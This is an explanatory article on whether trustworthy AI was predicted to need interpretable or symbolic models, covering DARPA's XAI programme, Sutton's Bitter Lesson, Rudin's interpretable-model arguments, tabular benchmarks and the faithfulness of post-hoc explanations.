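# Predictions that trustworthy AI would need interpretable or symbolic architectures, 2018 to 2025, and how they turned out

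## Black boxes, interpretable models and the predicted trade-off

A machine learning model is interpretable to the degree that a person can follow how it gets from its input to its output. Some models are short enough to check by hand, but large neural networks contain millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Between 2018 and 2025, many researchers argued that people could not trust such networks to hold conversations or make serious decisions, and that the field would need models people can read, programs built from explicit rules, or systems that combine rules with networks.

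Much of the argument was based on an assumed transparency-capability trade-off, in which a model must give up performance to become easier to understand. Some researchers accepted the trade-off and hoped to reduce it, while others denied that it existed. A third group cared little about it because they expected the most capable method to win whether or not anyone could understand it.

### One loan, decided three ways

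Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. The applicant has held the same job for four years, spends a quarter of their income on debts and has missed two payments in the past year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The bank might use a points table that gives 2 points for three years or more in one job and 3 points for debts below a third of income, takes away 2 points for each missed payment, and approves at 3 points. The applicant meets both conditions but has missed two payments, so the score is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the bank refuses. Anyone with the table can redo the sum and see that one fewer missed payment would have secured the loan. The table is an inherently interpretable model, which is one built so that people can read and check its computation, or a stated part of it. A statistician could have fitted the points to thousands of past loans instead of choosing them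 by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) warned that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. For tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns, a useful sign of interpretability is that the model uses few variables, because people can hold only a handful of things in mind at once.

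Or the bank might train a neural network on the same past loans. The network receives the three facts as numbers, say 0.4 for the job, 0.25 for the debts and 0.5 for the missed payments. One unit in its first layer multiplies them by the weights 0.7, −1.2 and 0.9 and adds the results: 0.28 − 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.43. Several hundred such units feed several hundred more, and the final unit outputs a 0.31 probability that the applicant will repay. The bank refuses anyone below 0.5. Its engineers can print every weight, but the 0.43 doesn't correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

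The network is a black box, a model that people cannot follow from input to output. Rudin says a model can be a black box because it is too complex or because it is secret, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same two reasons. They call for different remedies. If the bank kept its points table secret, the table would be a black box to the applicant, and publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing the network's weights would help very little, because the network would still be too complex to follow.

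The applicant may still want a reason. A separate program could make small changes to the inputs, record how the output of 0.31 changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. If the formula gives most weight to missed payments, the bank can tell the applicant so. This is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after training. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. A formula can imitate the network well and still be unfaithful. For example, a formula based on postcodes might reproduce most of the refusals even if the bank never gave the network postcodes, because postcodes correlate with debts and missed payments.

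Symbolic AI, an older tradition, reasons with explicit rules, facts and variables instead of learned weights. A lending program might use the rule "for any applicant X, if X missed two or more payments in the past year and X has no guarantor, refuse X." The variable lets one rule cover every applicant, and the program can list the rules it applied.

The bank's remaining option is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which joins a network to rules like that one. The network turns the applicant's bank statements into facts ("two missed payments", "no guarantor"), and the system applies the rules to those facts to reach a decision. People can check how the rules led from the facts to a refusal, but not how the network arrived at the facts. If the network mistook a bank transfer for a missed payment, the system would apply the rules correctly to false information. Researchers also disagree about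 how loosely the two parts can be joined for a system to still count as a hybrid.

### DARPA's programme and its chart

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, illustrated the trade-off in a widely copied picture. DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the project behind the programme's software toolkit.

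DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described early AI systems as mostly symbolic and able to print a trace of their inference steps, which served as the basis for an explanation. It said these systems were also expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, and that machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It predicted that the new systems would bring great benefits, but that their inability to explain themselves to users would limit their effectiveness.

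David Gunning, the programme's manager, showed the chart at a briefing for bidders on 11 August 2016 (Gunning 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). It had prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis, which was labelled "Explainability (notional)". Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had high accuracy and low explainability. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, had low accuracy and high explainability.

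The label was accurate because, as Rudin pointed out, the chart was not generated from data and neither axis had units. Rudin also asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, and called the necessary trade-off a myth. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a November 2017 DARPA update (Gunning, 2017), drew one curve for "today" and another for "tomorrow" under the heading of a goal. In 2019, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* again described the picture as a notional graph. The chart was meant to show researchers what to aim for, but others mistakenly used it as evidence.

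DARPA paid for several ways of reaching that goal. Some teams altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, and others developed models with a more readable structure. A third approach, model induction, was a post-hoc method that treated any existing model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its behaviour. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team.

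Some of the systems were hybrids. A team led by the University of California, Los Angeles, combined deep networks with And-Or graphs, which break a scene or event into parts and alternatives, and with predicate calculus, a formal logic. The research company PARC placed a model of human cognition on top of a deep network. DARPA did not want a return to hand-built expertise, though. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) accepted some background knowledge but ruled out "a manually intensive knowledge engineering effort".

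### Putting numbers on the axes

Unlike the chart, *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) is based on an experiment. The researchers trained five kinds of model on two medical tasks, detecting heart disease from a table of 303 patients with 13 features each and detecting tumours from 3,762 brain scans. They then showed about 100 medical students per task how each model presented its predictions, with no added explanation, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. The ratings below are medians.

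| Model | Accuracy, heart table | Accuracy, brain scans | Rating, heart table | Rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (a weighted sum) | 63.4% | 44.5% | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 58.0% | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between classes) | 82.3% | 65.7% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 77.5% | 66.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 89.5% | 2 | 2 |

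On the heart table, only linear regression differed from the other models by more than chance could explain. The network's ten-point lead over the decision tree was not statistically reliable with 303 patients. On the scans, the network was more than 20 points ahead of every other model. How much performance a readable model gave up therefore depended on the data, which a single curve cannot show. The ratings did not follow the expected order either. The students preferred the trees, although many versions of the chart show linear models as the easiest to understand.

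Answering "no tumour" for every scan would have been right 55% of the time, so linear regression's 44.5% is better evidence that the method is unsuited to raw pixels than that interpretable models in general are inaccurate. The students rated how good an explanation seemed, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Random forests probably did well because the students saw only some of the trees. The study is still a better guide than the notional chart, and it supports a trade-off far more clearly for images than for a small tabular dataset.

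### What the programme found

By July 2021 the programme had tested its systems on about 12,700 people, about 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Matt Turek, who succeeded Gunning as programme manager, summarised the results in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but it was less certain that the explanations helped them do the task. The task had to be hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting one could lower performance. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

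That last result is the most useful, because a person overseeing a machine needs help when the machine is wrong. But preference is weak evidence of benefit, and Turek's summary of the user studies gives no effect sizes. In one study, radiologists viewed example images chosen by a program to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. Predicting what a system will do is useful, especially for testers, but it is a different skill from catching its mistakes.

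There was also some evidence against the trade-off. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation algorithms to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same sort of evidence as it had in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are small, and the underlying model was still a deep network, but they show that work on explanation can improve accuracy. Users' trust in a driving system rose significantly more when they could give it advice than when they only received explanations from it.

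Turek's slides included the performance-explainability chart as well. Five years and 12,700 participants later, its title still carried the word "notional".

### The Bitter Lesson

Two years into DARPA's programme, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton gave a very different account of where AI was going. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit more computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

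The argument starts from the falling price of computing. A researcher with a project of a few years treats the available computing power as fixed, and the obvious way to improve a system is then to add what people know about the problem. This works at first. Later the gains level off, computing gets far cheaper, and a simpler method built on search or learning overtakes the careful one. Sutton gives four cases:

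- In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later.
- In speech recognition, statistical models won a DARPA competition in the 1970s against entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.
- In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

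Sutton's essay poses a problem for the expectation that readable systems would prevail, although it does not discuss interpretability. The readable part of a hybrid system is usually the part that people wrote, and Sutton argues that this part ends up holding the system back. Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". If so, a system that matches those contents may have no short description.

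DARPA and Sutton both thought hand-built symbolic systems had lost, but DARPA expected opacity to become the next limit on AI. Sutton saw no such limit and advised researchers to stop building their own discoveries into AI systems.

The essay has gaps as a forecast. Sutton chose the four cases and did not look for exceptions. The phrase "in the long run" sets no deadline. Even the winning methods included some human design. Sutton concedes that vision networks keep convolution, the built-in step of applying the same small filter across a whole image. The lesson may also have little force when the data leaves little for more computing to improve, as with the bank's three tidy columns. It also concerns only performance, so a method that wins on Sutton's terms can still be unsafe or illegal to use.

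### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton gave a direction, and within a year a team mostly at OpenAI had put a rate on it for language. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the computation spent on training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, from 768 to 1.5 billion. Given enough data, the results fitted this formula:

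L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. L is the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the token that came next. For one billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.38, which means that the network typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%. Two billion parameters lower the loss by 5%, to 2.25. Ten billion lower it to 1.99, or a probability of about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues had not trained a network that large by January 2020, so the last figure was a forecast.

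The loss falls steadily as models grow, but the exponent is so small that halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues said that the line had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later researchers usually added a constant for the error that scaling cannot remove, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can change from one setting to another.

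Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss, as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. This fits Sutton's view that clever design matters less than scale. However, they compared only ordinary networks, so the result does not test hybrids. A falling loss also does not show which abilities will appear at what size, whether the model's statements will be true, or whether anyone will be able to follow how it produced them.

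### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who predicted that trustworthy AI would need interpretable or symbolic designs were often making several separate claims at once: that interpretable models lose no accuracy, that opaque systems would fail at the tasks people wanted done, that users and regulators would refuse opaque systems, and that such systems are unsafe.

The answers can differ. The bank's network might predict repayment better than any points table and please every manager who uses it, yet wrongly turn away a group of good customers for years without anyone noticing. Its opacity would not have made it fail or led people to refuse it, but it would still be unsafe. A regulator might also ban a network that had never harmed anyone. A system's popularity is therefore evidence of whether people will refuse it, but almost no evidence of whether it is safe. Nor does a high test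 score show that people will accept the system.

A fair verdict on any of the claims needs a dated statement and an outcome that someone could measure.

| Claim | Dated statement | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models lose no accuracy | Rudin, 2018: on structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well | Accuracy of both kinds of model on the same data, with tables, images and language kept apart |
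| Opaque systems will fail | Forecasts that networks without symbolic parts would not master language or reasoning, as in Gary Marcus's case for hybrids | Whether such networks later did the tasks named in the forecast |
| Opaque systems will be refused | DARPA, 2016: inability to explain will limit effectiveness | Use by the public and professionals, laws, and regulators' decisions |
| Opaque systems are unsafe | Rudin, 2018: explaining black boxes instead of replacing them could do catastrophic harm | Recorded harms, and evidence that a readable model would have prevented them |

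Rudin's and DARPA's forecasts were both worded in ways that made them too easy to satisfy. Rudin's best-known claim is that there is not "necessarily" a trade-off, and a single dataset without one would prove it right. The claim that interpretable and black-box models often perform about equally on structured data is a better test because it can turn out wrong. DARPA predicted limited effectiveness, which could describe almost any disappointment. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported a more precise version, that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail, and use can be counted. DARPA's forecast also had no end date, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still repeated it in May 2022, after the programme had finished.

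Predictions about safety are the hardest to score, because harm from a black box does not show that its opacity was the cause. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air-quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Rudin cites pollution models that rated heavily polluted air as safe. Secrecy may have kept such an error hidden for longer, but a readable model can also be wrong about smoke. The relevant comparison is between the black box and whatever people would have used instead.

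A claim counts as having held if, by December 2026, the outcome matched what its author stated, and as having failed if the outcome contradicted it. It held in a narrower form if it proved true for only some of the data, tasks or users the author had in mind. It is unresolved if nobody has made the necessary comparison or if good studies disagree.

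## Do interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular decisions?

The claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy is strongest for tabular data, and Rudin gave its best-known defence. Rudin wrote that the belief that more complex models are more accurate is "often not true, particularly when the data are structured" and have "a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", such as a count of missed payments. For such data, Rudin saw "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers (deep networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones after preprocessing.

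Followers tend to drop "often" and "after preprocessing", and so claim that an interpretable model will always match a black box. Rudin's paper credits deep learning with "major performance gains" in computer vision, so critics who cite image recognition are raising a point Rudin already conceded. The claim is also about classifiers, which sort cases into groups, and this matters for the evidence below. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes problem might need a complete black box, but had not encountered one in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

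Much of the argument that interpretable models need not lose accuracy depends on preprocessing. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions significantly by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fitting again. Its most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few variables. A benchmark that tests every algorithm on the same finished table leaves out this process of correcting the data and refitting.

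### Why a simple model might be among the best

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off is the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a given class whose accuracy is almost as good as the best one's. As a formula:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past loans, the best model gets 740 right, and the bank sets ε at 0.01. The set then contains every model that gets at least 730 right. Chance typically moves accuracy measured on 1,000 loans by about 1.4 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to think the model with 740 is better than one with 730.

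Even a simple points table that uses three of 20 variables, with whole-number points between −10 and 10, can take about nine million forms. The bank needs only one of these tables to fall inside the set. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, some simple model probably comes close to one of its members.

Rudin offered this as a theory without proving it. The main evidence was that very different algorithms are often about equally accurate on the same dataset, which suggests that many good models exist. But those models could all be complicated. Which models count as good also depends on the best model anyone has found. If a new method gets 765 of the 1,000 loans right, the cutoff rises to 755 and the points table, with 730, no longer qualifies. Rudin suggested setting the cutoff relative to the accuracy of boosted trees, which was a sensible benchmark in 2018.

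### A three-rule list and COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the reader follows from the top until one applies. The algorithm CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced the following list from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
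3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the list predicts arrest. A 24-year-old with the same record meets none of the rules, so the list predicts no arrest. The cutoff at 24 is crude, but a defendant's lawyer can see and object to it.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this quantity:

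share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The user chooses λ, the amount of accuracy worth giving up to have one fewer rule. If λ = 0.01, a hypothetical list of three rules that gets 33% of cases wrong has a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 32.5% would raise the total to 0.325 + 0.04 = 0.365, so CORELS would leave it out. The formula can therefore sacrifice some accuracy for a shorter list, but Rudin in effect claims that, on many tables, extra rules soon stop improving accuracy much.

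Finding the best list is hard because there are too many candidates to try one by one. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of the candidates and solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Older algorithms add one condition at a time without optimizing the overall combination. Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would do, so comparisons with them can make interpretable models look worse than they are.

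Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the list uses only age, prior offences and sex. She reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data.

This is good evidence against COMPAS, but weaker evidence against complex models. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that COMPAS's secrecy and long questionnaire did not make it more accurate. For complex models, Rudin relies on other recidivism studies, which found standard machine learning and interpretable methods about equally accurate across several definitions of recidivism and types of crime. The similar accuracy may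 also mean that no method can predict rearrest very well from records like these.

The short list leaves less room for data-entry mistakes, a practical advantage that an accuracy score doesn't measure. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

### Additive models and the FICO challenge

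An additive model predicts with a sum of separate terms, each depending on one or two inputs, so that people can plot each term. With one input per term, the formula is:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns the score into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The loan applicant has four years in one job, debts at a quarter of income and two missed payments. Suppose the constant is 0.4 and a loan officer reads three values from the plots of the curves: +0.3 for the job, +0.2 for the debts and −1.1 for the missed payments. The score is −0.2, which means a 45% chance of repayment, so a bank that requires 50% refuses the loan. If the third plot shows −0.4 for a single missed payment, the officer can also work out that with one missed payment instead of two, the score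 would be 0.5 and the chance of repayment 62%.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds each curve from many small decision trees. The curves have steps, so they can follow sudden changes, such as a jump in risk at the second missed payment. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs.

In its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data.

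A tie was enough to support Rudin's argument, because the organisers had assumed that a black box was necessary. But credit records are close to the ideal case for her claim, since lenders already understand the variables, and we can't tell from one dataset how often such ties occur.

### What a sum of curves misses

An additive model with one input per term cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal chance and the outcome is their product. Whichever value the first input takes, the outcome averages zero, and the same is true of the second. Both curves are therefore flat and the model predicts zero every time, although the two inputs together determine the outcome exactly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gives the general rule that, when the inputs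 are independent, the variation that no sum of single-input curves can capture is exactly the variation due to interactions.

Interactions in real data are usually milder. In a model of bicycle rentals from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An additive model with one curve for the hour has to average the two patterns.

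The same study compared additive models with XGBoost on 24 real datasets. XGBoost is a boosted-tree program, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It beat the plain additive model on 12 of the 14 regression datasets, where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only five of the 10 classification datasets. This fits Rudin's claim, which was about classifiers.

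Adding terms for pairs of inputs recovers some of the lost accuracy but makes the model harder to read. An EBM with pair terms needed about 15 two-dimensional heatmaps per dataset. The study's own alternative, CALM, draws several curves for one input and labels each with the condition under which it applies, such as "working day". CALM never did worse than a plain additive model. Where XGBoost beat the plain model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap.

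Twenty-five people then answered questions about the bicycle models. They got 54% right from CALM's curves and 34% right from the heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the scores were 65% and 31%. Everyone saw the two conditions in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even with the curves, participants got nearly half the answers wrong, so a model that people can read in principle may still mislead them in practice. A fair measure of the accuracy lost to interpretability has to use a version of the model that people can read, without adding every heatmap that improves accuracy.

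### The claim on 51 datasets

The result of a single contest like FICO's can be due to luck, and published comparisons are often biased. Rudin complained in 2018 that researchers choose which algorithms and datasets to report and put less effort into tuning competing algorithms, which makes differences look larger than they are. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) addresses much of this complaint. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images, and tables with irreversible data leaks. They tested 200 randomly chosen settings for most models, and the EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings to search for it.

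TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. It compares models in pairs on each dataset, and the more accurate one wins. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. Ratings depend on which other methods are included, so those from different papers can't be compared directly. All the ratings below come from one leaderboard of 99 methods, dated October 2026, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. Entries marked "combined" blend several tuned versions of a model.

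| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,781 | 6.6% |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1,220 | 21.2% |
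| XGBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The best EBM entry is 105 points behind the best XGBoost entry, so XGBoost should win about 65% of their matches. Their margins of error do not overlap, so the difference is real across the whole benchmark. A single tuned EBM scores about the same as XGBoost on default settings. The single EBM is the fairer entry to compare for someone who wants to read the model, because a blend of several EBMs is harder to inspect.

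Rudin's sentence is compatible with this result, because a difference too small to detect on most individual datasets can still show up when researchers pool 51 of them. A bank that tests models on one table may correctly find no significant difference, even if boosted trees do rank higher across a benchmark.

By the Elo formula, however, the pretrained models should beat the best EBM entry in most matches: TabPFN-3 in about 89%, TabFM in about 95% and Kumo-Tabular in about 98%.

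### From wins to errors

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. For yes-or-no decisions, TabArena measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Winning with an AUC of 0.901 against 0.900 earns the same credit as winning with 0.95 against 0.70. A model that always won by a tiny margin would therefore have a very high rating but almost no practical advantage.

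The last column of the table corrects for this. *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as 1 − (best error / this model's error), averaged over the datasets. A gap of 20% means the best method for each dataset has, on average, 20% less error than the model.

For yes-or-no decisions, the error is one minus the AUC, which makes it possible to turn the gaps into something more familiar. On the 38 classification datasets alone, the average gap was 22.1% for the best EBM entry, 20.1% for XGBoost, 14.0% for TabPFN-3, 7.4% for TabFM and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular. Imagine a typical dataset on which the EBM has an AUC of 0.900. The other models would then score roughly as follows:

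- XGBoost: 0.902
- TabPFN-3: 0.909
- TabFM: 0.916
- Kumo-Tabular: 0.917

The conversion is approximate because it applies an average over many datasets to a single one, and because tasks with more than two classes use a different error measure. In this example, the additive classifier's AUC is about 0.002 lower than that of boosted trees. The gap between the additive classifier and the best pretrained model is about eight times as large.

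Additive models do less well on regression. The same calculation on TabArena's 13 regression datasets puts the EBM's errors about 6% above XGBoost's and 19% above Kumo-Tabular's. The 24-dataset comparison with XGBoost found the same pattern, so two separate studies suggest that the claim is weaker for regression than for classification.

### Pretraining reaches the table

Until recently, a model for tabular data learned each table from scratch. A pretrained tabular model has already learned a general way to make predictions by training on a very large number of other tables. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as taking the labelled examples in a new table as context and leaving its own weights unchanged. For example, a bank would give the model its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and the model would predict the outcome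 for that applicant.

Google's TabFM has about 400 million parameters and was trained only on artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, generates columns that follow it, and hides some of the answers for the network to predict. Training for TabAbax, built by Cheng and colleagues, starts with 500,000 steps on 64 tables each, or 32 million tables.

This looks like an instance of Sutton's bitter lesson in the domain where the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy was strongest. A general method using a great deal of computation overtook models that specialists had tuned for each table. But a bigger network is only part of the explanation. TabAbax has 29 million parameters and rates 1,676, above TabPFN-3. Cheng and colleagues also retrained an earlier model on better artificial tables without changing its design, which produced about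 two-thirds of their improvement on regression. People had to decide what realistic artificial data should look like, so the method still relies on human knowledge through its training data.

The new models are also harder to follow than the boosted trees they overtook. A prediction about one applicant depends on the network's weights and on every past loan the bank supplies as context. Cai and colleagues traced how predictions form inside several of these networks. In TabICLv2, the final third of the layers accounted for 84% of the movement in the model's confidence in the right answer, compared with 52% in TabPFN-3. These measurements show where the prediction changes, but they don't give a loan officer a reason for the decision.

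Random splits may make the pretrained models look somewhat better than they would in practice. TabArena tests a model on rows drawn at random from the same table, whereas a bank uses old loans to judge future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tests on later periods and on groups not seen in training. LightGBM's errors were about 13% larger than TabFM's on TabArena and about 8% larger on BeyondArena. The datasets also differ, so the change of test may not be the only reason the gap is smaller. BeyondArena's leaderboard doesn't include EBM, so we don't know how the additive model ranks under these harder conditions.

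The claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy has therefore held in a narrower form. Simple classifiers are still nearly as accurate as the boosted trees that Rudin named in 2018, and many single datasets showed no detectable difference between them. An additive model is usually less accurate than the best methods of October 2026, by more than a trivial amount.

### When the remaining gap matters

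Raising AUC from 0.900 to 0.917 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the model misranks 83 instead of 100. A lender with a million customers would pay for that improvement, but a judge deciding one defendant's case has less reason to care about it, especially if a typing error in a long form could change the score by more than switching models would.

The benchmark scores also include some accuracy that models would lose in real use. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to detect the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. In a test on images from the same hospitals, this shortcut would raise the network's score. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. That is plausible, but someone would still have had to inspect the model and recognise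 the mistake.

Decision-makers also often have to add facts that the model never saw. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge can see the omission at once in a three-rule list. These are good reasons to accept a slightly less accurate model, but they are separate from the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy.

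Rudin's side has since put more weight on noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a position paper by Rudin, Chudi Zhong and colleagues, makes the Rashomon argument mainly for tabular problems in which the outcome depends partly on chance. In such problems many models do about equally well, so a simple one is more likely to be among them. This fits the ties on rearrest and credit default, where two people with identical records can turn out differently. The paper also implies that the argument is weaker where the inputs nearly determine the outcome. It predates the three pretrained models in the table, so it does not address them.

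Rudin argued that people who can read a model can repair the data and end up with better predictions. This argument from preprocessing is now somewhat weaker, because readable models are no longer the only ones that make it easy to improve the data. Kong and colleagues automated a version of this process for a black box, TabFM. In TabFM-Auto, a language model writes new features for each dataset, tests them and tries again, while TabFM itself stays fixed. The average classification error fell from 0.0957 to 0.0921, about 4%. TabFM-Auto keeps whatever improves the test score, so it may not catch a false assumption that a person would notice. An additive model might also gain just as much from better features.

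A bank would ideally know in advance whether a black box would be clearly more accurate on its own data. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) checked whether hundreds of properties of TabArena's 51 datasets, such as size, missing values and how strongly the columns overlap, were linked to the pretrained models' advantage. Only one had a stable link, and using it to predict which type of model would win on a new dataset worked no better than always picking the type that wins more often. Fifty-one datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern.

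For now, the bank has to fit both kinds of model to its own data and compare them. The interpretable model is quick to fit. In the 24-dataset study, an EBM took a median of four seconds on a laptop.

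## Can explanations produced after training be relied on?

If the bank fits both models and the network is clearly more accurate, it can keep the network and add a program that explains each decision afterwards. Rudin's second main argument is that nobody should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. Rudin wrote that "explanations must be wrong" in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), an early version of the paper discussed above.

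### From a 90% match to no trust at all

If an explanation were completely faithful to what the network computes, it would be equivalent to the network, and since people can read it, the bank could use it instead of the network. Any explanation that the bank still needs alongside the network must therefore differ from it for some applicants. Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users cannot tell which ones. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

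The argument's first step holds for any attempt to describe the whole network in a simpler form, but not for narrower statements. The bank might tell the applicant, "With one missed payment instead of two, the network would have approved you." Its engineers can check this by running the network on the altered application. If the network approves it, the statement is exactly true, although it is far shorter than the network and leaves out a great deal.

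Users can sometimes tell when an explanation is wrong. The bank has both programs, so it can compare their outputs for every applicant and withhold the explanation wherever they differ. This check misses explanations that, like the postcode formula, give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's argument is much harder to answer in those cases. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, yet an explanation model could reproduce their predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A judge who read that rule would believe something false about the model, however often the outputs matched. Rudin proposed calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

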